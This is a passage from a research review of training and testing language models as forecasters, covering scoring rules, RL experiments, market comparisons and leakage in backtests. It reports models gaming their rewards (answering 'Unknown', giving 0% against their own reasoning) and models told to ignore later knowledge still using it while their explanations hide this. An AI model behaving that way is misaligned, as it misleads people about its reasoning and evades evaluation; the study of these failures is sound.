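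**Later forecasts.** A trainer can instead keep the long question and score today's forecast against a later one, for example the market price a month from now. This works in theory because an honest forecaster cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she thought that next month's better-informed forecast would be higher on average, she should raise her own today. Call the later forecast r and its expected value q. The expected squared error of a report f is then

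(f − q)² + Var(r),

which has the same form as the Brier score's expected value and is also smallest when f = q. The noise is much lower, however. For a 70% event, the outcome has a variance of 0.21. If the price typically moves by ten points in a month, its variance is only 0.01. Telling a forecaster who says 60% from one who says 70% took 336 outcomes in the earlier example, but it takes only 16 later prices.

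Training on market prices instead of waiting for outcomes depends on the prices being right on average, because a model trained on prices, like Levy's, also learns the traders' mistakes. Using the model's own later forecasts is riskier, because a model that never changed its forecasts would match them perfectly. A trainer needs some real outcomes to detect either problem.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that will never resolve. The method splits forecasters with strong records into two groups that don't communicate, and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to match them is to look for it too.

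Forecasters can also match each other without doing the work. If the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, everyone could answer zero and match perfectly. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always does the work can rule this out, if the others know she is there, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. They add that the method may also fail if forecasters copy a bias they expect in the other group, leave out information the others are unlikely to have, or collude with a friend.

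One test of reciprocal scoring used questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win $100 for the best Brier scores and others for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, while a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. A second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, slightly favoured Brier scoring over reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

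That is good evidence that people work as hard to match experts' forecasts as to match real outcomes. It is weaker evidence about unanswerable questions, because the superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Nobody on either side would have that incentive when forecasting the effects of a policy over 50 years.

Language models would also agree for bad reasons more easily than people would. Bosse and colleagues used three Gemini agents to resolve questions. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, at least 100 times. If two copies of one model predict each other's forecasts, they can score well even when both make the same mistakes.

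**Self-resolving markets.** Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. After every report the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last report takes the place of the outcome. Participants are paid for improving on the report before theirs:

r ln(f/g) + (1 − r) ln((1 − f)/(1 − g)),

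where g is the previous report, f is the participant's own and r is the last. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if it ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. The last few participants get a flat fee.

Paying forecasters for agreement tempts them to push others towards certainty, because two forecasters who agree on 95% have a better expected log score (−0.20) than two who agree on 70% (−0.61). Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having enough people report between a forecaster and the last one, each with fresh information, that one misleading report hardly affects the last. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest.

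The proof assumes that the participants are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and hold evidence that is independent once the true answer is given. People who argue about policy seldom start from the same beliefs, and economists who have all read the same few studies of the minimum wage don't hold independent evidence. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares such a market to a bubble with no fundamental value. It also rejects one apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers settled that market at the final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had placed their bets expecting real results to settle it.

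### Forecasts over 25 years

None of these substitutes shows how well anyone forecasts the distant future. Old predictions are hard to score because, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy notes, their wording is often too vague and the statistics needed to check them may no longer exist. Even one of the three-month questions in Bosse and colleagues' check was lost because a US government shutdown stopped data collection.

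Tetlock's early research on experts is an exception. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last questions resolved in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores.

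Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 across the three periods, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy declined two and a half times as fast with longer periods as it did on proliferation. Both groups still beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of border change, which nobody could have known in 1997. Some political developments are therefore partly predictable decades ahead, though the evidence here is modest. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance.

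The study is also relevant to a serious objection, that training on questions that resolve quickly teaches a model to expect little change. Most such questions do reward that expectation. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 70.6% of the questions resolved "no". So did almost all questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, though many of those plans may well go ahead later.

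On the nuclear questions, a forecaster who always answered 0% would have had a Brier score equal to the share of countries that changed status.

| Period | Changes | Brier score for "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.024 |
| 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.095 |
| 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.119 |

Over five years, this rule was about as accurate as the specialists, who scored 0.02, and slightly more accurate than the others, who scored 0.03. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists were much more accurate than the rule. The objection is therefore right about anyone who learns to answer "no" from short-term questions and keeps giving that answer on long-term ones.

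A forecaster who learns the rate of change can avoid this mistake. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in any quarter, independently of the others, "probably not" is right for each quarter, but the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. But short questions measure such rates poorly. If a model puts the quarterly chance at 2% instead of 5%, this worsens its score by an average of only 0.0009 per question, and by the formula in the previous section, detecting the error takes about 840 independent questions. Over ten years, the same model would give the event a 55% chance instead of 87%, which would worsen its average score by about 0.10.

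People give higher probabilities for longer periods, but usually not high enough. Someone who gives a border change a 10% chance in five years should give it 41% in 25 years if the risk stays constant. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose by less than a constant risk would imply, and the proliferation specialists came closest. A trained model may do better at this arithmetic. After OpenForecaster was trained on short-term questions, its probabilities for events as far ahead as 2028 were more consistent with one another, though they could still be wrong.

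In Tetlock's study, long-range forecasters underestimated border changes but overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, so a trainer cannot correct a model by raising all its long-range probabilities of change.

Rare catastrophes are harder still. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. One outcome in 25 years is far too little evidence to tell which group had judged the danger correctly.

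## Training experiments: models rewarded for matching outcomes

Several groups have trained existing language models on questions that resolve within weeks or months. They rewarded the model for forecasts that matched the outcomes, then tested it on questions it had not seen. Training usually made the model a much better forecaster, and sometimes made a small model forecast as well as far larger ones. Only two of these experiments also scored a market or crowd on the same questions, and the market or crowd forecast better both times. All the tests were backtests, run when the researchers could already look up the outcomes.

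### Gains over the untrained model

In their 2025 experiment with Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1 model. For each of 10,000 yes/no questions, they picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. An answer without a readable probability received the lowest possible reward.

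They then mixed in about 100,000 questions that Lightning Rod Labs had generated automatically. The company sells this kind of system and employs three of the five authors. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
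| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The calibration gap is the average distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies when forecasts are sorted into ten equal groups. ReMax is an algorithm that compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of a group's average reward.

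The best trained model's score came from combining seven forecasts, which would probably have helped the untrained model too. Combining cannot explain most of the gain, because the GRPO model scored nearly as well and Turtel and colleagues do not describe its forecasts as combined. The synthetic questions seem to have mattered less than their number suggests. A ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199, and adding ten times as many synthetic questions and combining forecasts improved that by only 0.009.

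A second experiment from the same company shows a larger improvement. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 5,120 generated yes/no questions, with the log score as the reward. The model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated ones. The untrained 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.211 and 0.226 on the same two sets. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained smaller model was no substitute for training, since it helped slightly on the Metaculus questions and hurt slightly on the generated ones.

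But the untrained model was barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Always forecasting the share of questions that resolve "yes" scores 0.21 if that share is 30% and 0.16 if it is 20%. At 20%, this forecast would have beaten the trained model on the Metaculus set. The comparison includes neither this kind of forecast nor a market price, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning that most questions resolve "no".

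OpenForecaster had a different task, which was to name an answer, such as the next prime minister, and give the probability that it was right. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on their 52,183 news questions plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. They tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, written from five outlets not used for the training questions. Its probabilities scored better than those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size. It also gave the right answer more often than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, but less often than some other large models.

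OpenForecaster's advantage over gpt-oss-120b depended on the type of question. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was significantly better than every other model compared, including OpenForecaster. OpenForecaster beat DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on these questions.

Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model that had never had reinforcement learning of this kind, gained more. Its accuracy rose by 25 percentage points and was still rising when Chandak and colleagues ran out of questions. Such experiments are also cheap by the standards of the field. The final OpenForecaster run took about 1,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and generating the training questions cost $2,200.

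### How training went wrong

The reward depends only on the final probability, and several runs produced unwanted behaviour, whether or not it scored well. Turtel and colleagues trained a model with plain GRPO, which favours exaggerated forecasts because it divides by the standard deviation. Of the model's forecasts, 39.3% were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. The model's written reasoning was that he would certainly mention the country, but its forecast for at least 20 mentions was 0%.

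Leaving out the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some of the model's answers became incoherent. On a question about how many yards the quarterback Patrick Mahomes would run in the Super Bowl, its reasoning switched between English and Chinese within a sentence. Other answers broke off into fragments. The Brier score depends only on the final forecast, so it doesn't penalize incoherent reasoning. For the larger run, Turtel and colleagues therefore deducted reward for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations. This reduced the incoherence but didn't eliminate it, and 13.1% of that run's forecasts were extreme.

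Ye and colleagues confirmed on a much larger model that the division can undo the benefit of training. They trained two copies with the log score as the reward, one with the division and one without. On their main test, the copy with the division had a Brier score of 0.779, worse than the untrained model's 0.731, while the copy without it improved to 0.687. The two copies gave the right answer about equally often.

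A proper score can discourage useful guesses even when the algorithm is sound. Chandak and colleagues scored an open-ended answer as 1 − (1 − q)² if it was right and −q² if it was wrong, where q is the stated probability. Zero is the score for having no confidence at all, and higher is better. If a guess has a chance p of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, its expected score is

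p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p².

A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth only 0.0025, which is hard to distinguish from the score of zero for not guessing. A model trained on this score answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues solved this by adding 1 to the reward for every right answer, which raises the value of the same guess to 0.0525. The bonus does not depend on q, so reporting the true probability is still best. With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy rose. Rewarding accuracy alone was worse than either of these rewards, because the model became so overconfident that its average score was below zero.

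Turtel and colleagues used each Polymarket question only once and in date order, to avoid overfitting. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on its questions five times and found no notable difference between date order and random order. One possible reason for the different approaches to repetition is that a model can memorise "yes" more easily than a name, since this kind of training can only reinforce a name the model has already produced. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

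After getting weaker results from resolved questions, Levy trained on market prices instead. The main experiment used the 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions then open on Polymarket, each with a short summary of web information. Levy rewarded small Qwen models for coming close to the current price. A 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the market's probabilities than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

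That result is not direct evidence about outcomes, because the price was both the training target and the test standard. The summaries came from live web searches, which can also return betting odds. Levy suggested that other groups got weaker results because they trained on noisy outcomes rather than prices. The later experiments are evidence against this explanation, because the models in *Future-as-Label* and Ye and colleagues' study learned from outcomes alone and beat several larger models.

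### Research before the forecast and as part of it

Most of these models received a fixed set of headlines or passages and could not look for more. Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, put more effort into gathering information, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Search agents first researched each question and condensed their findings into a prompt. For a question about whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would look for news of military movements in the Caribbean, Trump's statements and the condition of the Venezuelan economy.

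The forecasting model then described several scenarios, each with a weight and a spread of dates on which the event might happen. Suppose it gave 30% weight to a scenario with an 80% chance of an attack before the deadline, and 70% weight to one with a 5% chance. The program would combine these into a forecast of 27.5% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%).

Training changed only the forecasting model, gpt-oss-120b. On yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025, its baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, just above the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Forecasting 18.8% on every question scores 22.3, so training increased the model's lead over that constant forecast from 16.3 points to 23.5.

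Without the research and the scenario tools, the same model gained only 3 points from training and never reached 38.6, the full system's score before training. The research and tools together therefore improved the score more than training did, although Mantic did not report how much each contributed.

The timing of the questions weakens this result. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some concerned events during or after the test quarter. The model never trained on the test questions, but a research summary for a question from November 2025 may well have mentioned events in May. The write-up does not explain how Mantic dealt with this overlap. Thinking Machines, which published the write-up, also has an interest in the result because Mantic used its paid training service.

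Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained their model to search for evidence as well as to forecast. Their system, AlphaBet, uses GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. On each forecast date, the model chose what to search for in a news archive cut off at that date, selected articles to read and ran calculations. The reward for the final forecast then reinforced or discouraged everything the model had written, including its search terms.

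They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events between August 2025 and February 2026. The model forecast each event on at least three dates, which made 3,965 tasks. Zhipu released the model in July 2025, so its original training data could not have contained the outcomes. The test events closed later, between March and May 2026.

Most of the events had more than two possible answers, so Ye and colleagues calculated the Brier score by adding up the squared errors for all the answers, which gives a score from 0 (best) to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. The answer it rated most likely was right for 50.5% of events, up from 41.6% before training. On a second benchmark, FutureX, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528, compared with 0.497 for Claude.

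Another version, trained on one date per event, scored 0.668 on the main test, so one forecast for each of about 1,000 outcomes produced 60% of the improvement. The additional dates produced the rest, even though they added no new outcomes. They helped most with forecasts made more than 14 days before an event closed, where the gain was 0.072, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. Training on earlier dates gives the model practice at forecasting with less evidence, before the answer is nearly obvious.

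The version of the model that kept notes from one date to the next did slightly worse than the version that started afresh each time. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the reward for each forecast applied only to the work done on that date, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

### What the models learned

A better score can come from finding better evidence, using the same evidence better, or having more sensible default probabilities. Ye and colleagues separated these causes by saving the articles the model found before and after training, then giving them to forecasters who could not search. The table shows the Brier scores on the main test.

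| Forecaster | Question only | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The trained model, using articles it found itself, scores 0.074 better than the untrained model using its own. About 0.035 of this improvement appears even when the forecaster sees only the question. Another 0.025 comes from making better use of the same articles, and only 0.014, about a fifth of the total, comes from finding better ones. All four forecasters did better with the articles found after training, so the benefit of those articles was not limited to the model that found them.

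Given only the question and no articles, the untrained model did worse than assigning every answer the same probability, which scores 0.771. The trained model did very slightly better than this baseline. Training had mostly taught it not to be confident when it lacked information, which is valuable in an adviser but different from knowing about politics.

Those figures also suggest that the model did not learn many facts about recent events. Training on questions about late 2025 could teach a model who holds office or which wars are still going on, which would help it for a few months without making it a better forecaster. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose knowledge extends to February 2026, scored 0.725 without articles, so recent knowledge probably helps on these questions. The trained model did much worse. But this evidence covers only 1,028 events, and the much larger question sets may have taught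 more facts.

We can only estimate how much of the gain in the two Lightning Rod experiments came from better calibration. If the calibration gap is the same size in every group of forecasts, it adds its square to the Brier score. On the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, the gap fell from 0.218 to 0.104, so its square fell by about 0.036, just over half of the total improvement of 0.068. In the Polymarket experiment, the square fell by only 0.004, out of a total improvement of 0.025. Uneven gaps would change these shares, but the difference between the experiments makes sense because the first model started out much worse calibrated.

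The rest of the gain should come mostly from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, with help from combining seven forecasts in the Polymarket experiment. So training on outcomes did more than correct overconfidence, but when the starting model was badly overconfident, that correction was easy and accounted for a large part of the gain.

In Mantic's results, the best combination of five forecasts used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score most, followed by leaving out the trained model, while the other models could be replaced with little or no effect on the score. The trained model must therefore have made different errors from the leading models, rather than learning to imitate them. But Mantic seems to have chosen and scored the combination on the same questions, which exaggerates the benefit of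 combining forecasts, and a model can make different errors without understanding events better.

### Transfer to other tasks

If training on short-term questions improved judgment in general, the improvement should carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained on. The nearest such task is answering another type of forecasting question, and even there the evidence is mixed. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions and another on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. On open-ended test questions, the score rose from −0.009 to 0.086 for the first copy but only to 0.004 for the second. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on Metaculus' yes/no questions. Training on a mixture of the two types improved forecasts on both.

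Some of the improvement in calibration transferred to questions that aren't about the future. Without searching, OpenForecaster was better calibrated than its untrained version on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). A model that has learned to give low probabilities to weak guesses can do the same on a chemistry question, and a developer could have it answer "I don't know" when its confidence is below, say, 10%. These results support the idea that training on outcomes improves calibration generally, but they don't show that the model reasons better about sanctions or elections.

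Logical consistency improved less clearly. The test checked whether a model's probabilities for related events, as far ahead as 2028, fitted together. For example, the chance that two events both happen cannot be higher than the chance of either one. One measure of a violation is how much a trader could gain by betting on the inconsistent probabilities, and another treats the differences as statistical errors.

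| Check | Change in violations, trading measure | Change in violations, statistical measure |
|---|---|---|
| One event and another both happen | −75% | −42% |
| One event implies another | −67% | −39% |
| The same question in different words | −33% | −17% |
| An event and its opposite | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | −15% | −4% |

Training made the model worse at the simplest check in the table, which is whether the probabilities it gives for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, far more than the detailed results support. The smaller totals in the table are safer to use because they match the ten separate checks.

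The OpenForecaster method did not transfer well to a model that does its own research. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air on newly generated questions, each with a fixed set of passages, and then let the trained model do its own searches. Its Brier score improved on FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened on their main test, from 0.731 to 0.765. It used the research tools an average of 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

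Ye and colleagues attribute the weaker gain to thinner evidence. This is plausible, because training on ready-made passages did not reward the model for continuing to search. The scoring also put OpenForecaster's method at a disadvantage. The method produces one answer with one probability, so Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other answers, even when some were much more likely than others.

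### Trained models against the market

A developer benefits when training improves a model, but an official who can already look up a market price needs to know whether the model adds anything to it. In the Polymarket experiment, training narrowed the gap between the model and the market from 0.064 to 0.039, or by about 40%. Ye and colleagues used the log score to compare AlphaBet with the crowd. The probability AlphaBet assigned to the right answer was, on a geometric average, about 67% of the crowd's. Before training, it was about 48%, no better than assigning every answer the same probability.

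Neither comparison is entirely fair to the models. Traders can follow any source in any language, while AlphaBet had an archive of English-language news and the Polymarket model was given only headlines. A model's forecasts might also contain information that the price does not reflect, even if they are worse overall. Turtel and colleagues tested this with simulated bets. For each question, the model bought one share, which pays $1 if the bet wins, on the side to which it gave a higher probability than the market did. It paid the last quoted price plus one cent for costs.

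The two best trained models made $52 and $54 on about $430 of bets, a return of roughly 12%, and o1 made $39. On questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%, the ReMax model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market price was close to 0% or 100%, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole profit. The market's Brier score of 0.151 implies a standard deviation of about 39 cents per bet, or about $14 over 1,265 independent bets, and the $52 profit is nearly four times that. But the $13 lead over o1 could be luck, and any related questions would make the uncertainty larger.

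The profit is also weaker evidence for training than it looks, because every model in the simulation made money, including the untrained one. The trained ReMax model paid an average of 34 cents per share, so it mostly bought the side that traders considered less likely. Any forecaster whose probabilities are closer to 50% than the market's will do the same. If unlikely outcomes happened more often than usual in this set, a model could have profited just by keeping its probabilities closer to 50%. A rule that always bought the cheaper side would have tested this, but the simulation did not include one. The simulation also assumed that somebody would have sold at the last quoted price, which is doubtful for questions with few trades.

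These results average over very different kinds of questions. A model that gets better at predicting how often a president will say a word or how far a quarterback will run has learned something about evidence and probability, but perhaps little about policy.

In autumn 2025, Mantic beat the community prediction in the Metaculus Cup with general-purpose models that it had not trained further, so the result is not evidence about this training. In the account published by Thinking Machines, Mantic says that, to its knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained the leading general models for forecasting. An outside company cannot check this, because developers do not publish everything they train on. If a frontier laboratory did include resolved questions, the "untrained" models in these comparisons had already received some of this training, and the experiments would understate its effect.

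## Tests on past events and the leakage of known outcomes

Backtests like those in the previous section measure forecasting only if the model receives no information from after the forecast date. If it does receive such information, this is called leakage, and it can affect the results more than the training does.

*ForecastGym* (2026) is a benchmark that stores search results on the day of each forecast. With the stored results, forecasts on 60 questions had a Brier score of 0.224. After the questions had resolved, the researchers searched again through the same service with its date filter on, and the score improved to 0.137. This 0.087 difference is larger than the gain from training in any of the yes/no experiments described above.

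### How an answer leaks

The most direct source of leakage is the model's training text. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and asked it whether a new country would join NATO that year. The model answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, although those votes took place in March 2023.

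The usual precaution is to ask only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. But developers publish that date to warn users when answers become unreliable, and the training data may include later material. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. The model was asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and its answer was that there was no record of a meeting. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, its answer described their meeting of 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that the model may have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

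Later facts can also enter through the instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Training data can also end before the stated cutoff. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of the open model OLMo-2 and found that its Federal Reserve documents stopped in November 2022, a year before the official cutoff. A tester who overlooks this gap will mistake missing knowledge for poor judgment and underrate the model.

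Outcomes can also leak through web search. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but publishers often update a page without changing its date, and even an unchanged article may appear beside a sidebar of current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the nine months before the award. One page, dated 14 January, highlighted the prize. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), an audit of Google and DuckDuckGo, found leaks in both.

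Even if every page is old, today's search engine determines which ones appear. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. That date became associated with the Electoral College through the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Revisions to economic data can leak later information into tests on past events. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model that forecasts Enron's future from such a database uses accounts that no investor had at the time. Revisions to ordinary statistics cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a statistics office first reports growth of 1.8% and later revises it to 2.3%. If the question was whether the first estimate would exceed 2%, a tester who looks up the figure today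 may wrongly score the answer as yes. A model given the revised figure as background for the next quarter's forecast also has information that no forecaster had then.

Finally, the choice of questions can reveal the answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be "no", because it could not have resolved "yes" before April 2026. A trainer introduces this bias by collecting questions as soon as they resolve. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 test set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another set were trivial for the same reason.

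Questions written from later news reports give away answers through their wording. One benchmark includes a question about whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit, which nobody would have asked in advance. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that more than 90% of the benchmark's questions are over-specific in this way. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of its yes/no questions correctly.

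### Inflation forecasts in a simulated past

Economists often backtest a language model by telling it to imagine an earlier date. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used Google's PaLM this way and reported smaller errors in most years than the Survey of Professional Forecasters. However, Arunkumar and colleagues point out that PaLM's training text covered the period it was forecasting.

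In *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed working paper, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared this method with real forecasting. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. The model had no internet access. In October 2025 they sent it almost the same prompt with dates from January 2019 to April 2024. Each prompt told the model to treat the given date as the present and to use no information that became available later.

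They averaged the forecasts for the current month and compared them with the Cleveland Fed's, which estimates each month's inflation daily before the official figure appears. They took April 2023 as the model's cutoff, though another OpenAI page listed December. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's error | Cleveland Fed's error | Ratio | GPT-4 Turbo wrong about direction | Cleveland Fed wrong about direction |
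|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dates, before cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Simulated dates, after cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live, from May 2024 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The model's error was smallest in the live period only because inflation had calmed down and was easier to forecast, so the ratio of its error to the Cleveland Fed's is a better measure of its performance. Before the cutoff, the model tracked the large swings of 2021 and 2022 and seemed competitive with a specialised forecasting system. After the cutoff, it was wrong more often than right about whether inflation would rise or fall. Its live forecasts for the year ahead started at about the same level and followed the same path regardless of when it made them, so new inflation figures barely affected them.

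One set of answers looks like plain recall. When the prompt put the date in May 2021, 17.5% of the model's answers forecast inflation of 8.6% for May 2022, close to the actual figure of 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the ten years before the prompt's date.

The comparison doesn't isolate leakage, because some of the deterioration must come from missing news. By the middle of 2024 the model did not know the previous month's inflation rate, while the Cleveland Fed updates its estimate every day. Alam and colleagues gave the model the top ten Bing results, which made its forecasts move more but not necessarily closer to the truth. The periods after the cutoff last only 12 and 14 months, and GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so its poor live record is weak evidence about current models. The results matter mainly for evaluation, since anyone who had tested the model only on simulated dates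 before the cutoff would have judged it far too favourably.

### Telling a model to forget

Li and colleagues tested how well such instructions work on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They took 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models might know the answers, and the other 276 had resolved after every cutoff. They told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. If the models could ignore what they knew, they would do equally well on both sets.

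The instruction removed 48% of the gap and left 52%. People found the two sets about equally hard, since Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (Those averages seem to describe models without the instruction, because 52% of a 0.13 gap is about 0.07, which matches the gaps that Li and colleagues report with it.)

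The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where this kind of test would be most useful. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. Alam and colleagues had worried about the opposite, that a model might easily avoid mentioning a famous election while still recalling an obscure statistic. They cite *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), which documented cases of perfect recall of economic data. Both views can be true, because a model can leave an election out of its explanation while the result still influences its forecast.

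Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal this. Under the instruction, Li and colleagues found no forbidden facts in 98.8% of the explanations from models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, compared with 98.2% for the others. Yet the reasoning models had the larger remaining gap, 0.097 against 0.067. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10% to 20% as a starting point, and settled on 4%. This is reasonable use of base rates, but a model that knew the war had continued might have written the same explanation.

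### Measuring leakage and correcting the score

A model's score can also fall after its cutoff without any leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Relative to the human crowd, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061. None could have memorised the answers, but their training data was more out of date for the later questions.

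Li and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. This shows that the questions were not simply easy. But DeepSeek had also read more about the weeks before each outcome, so the comparison can't separate memory of the answer from knowledge of the background.

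Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone cannot separate forecasting skill from leakage, so estimating leakage requires some outside reference. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, leakage could have lowered that score by anything from 0 to 0.85, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range.

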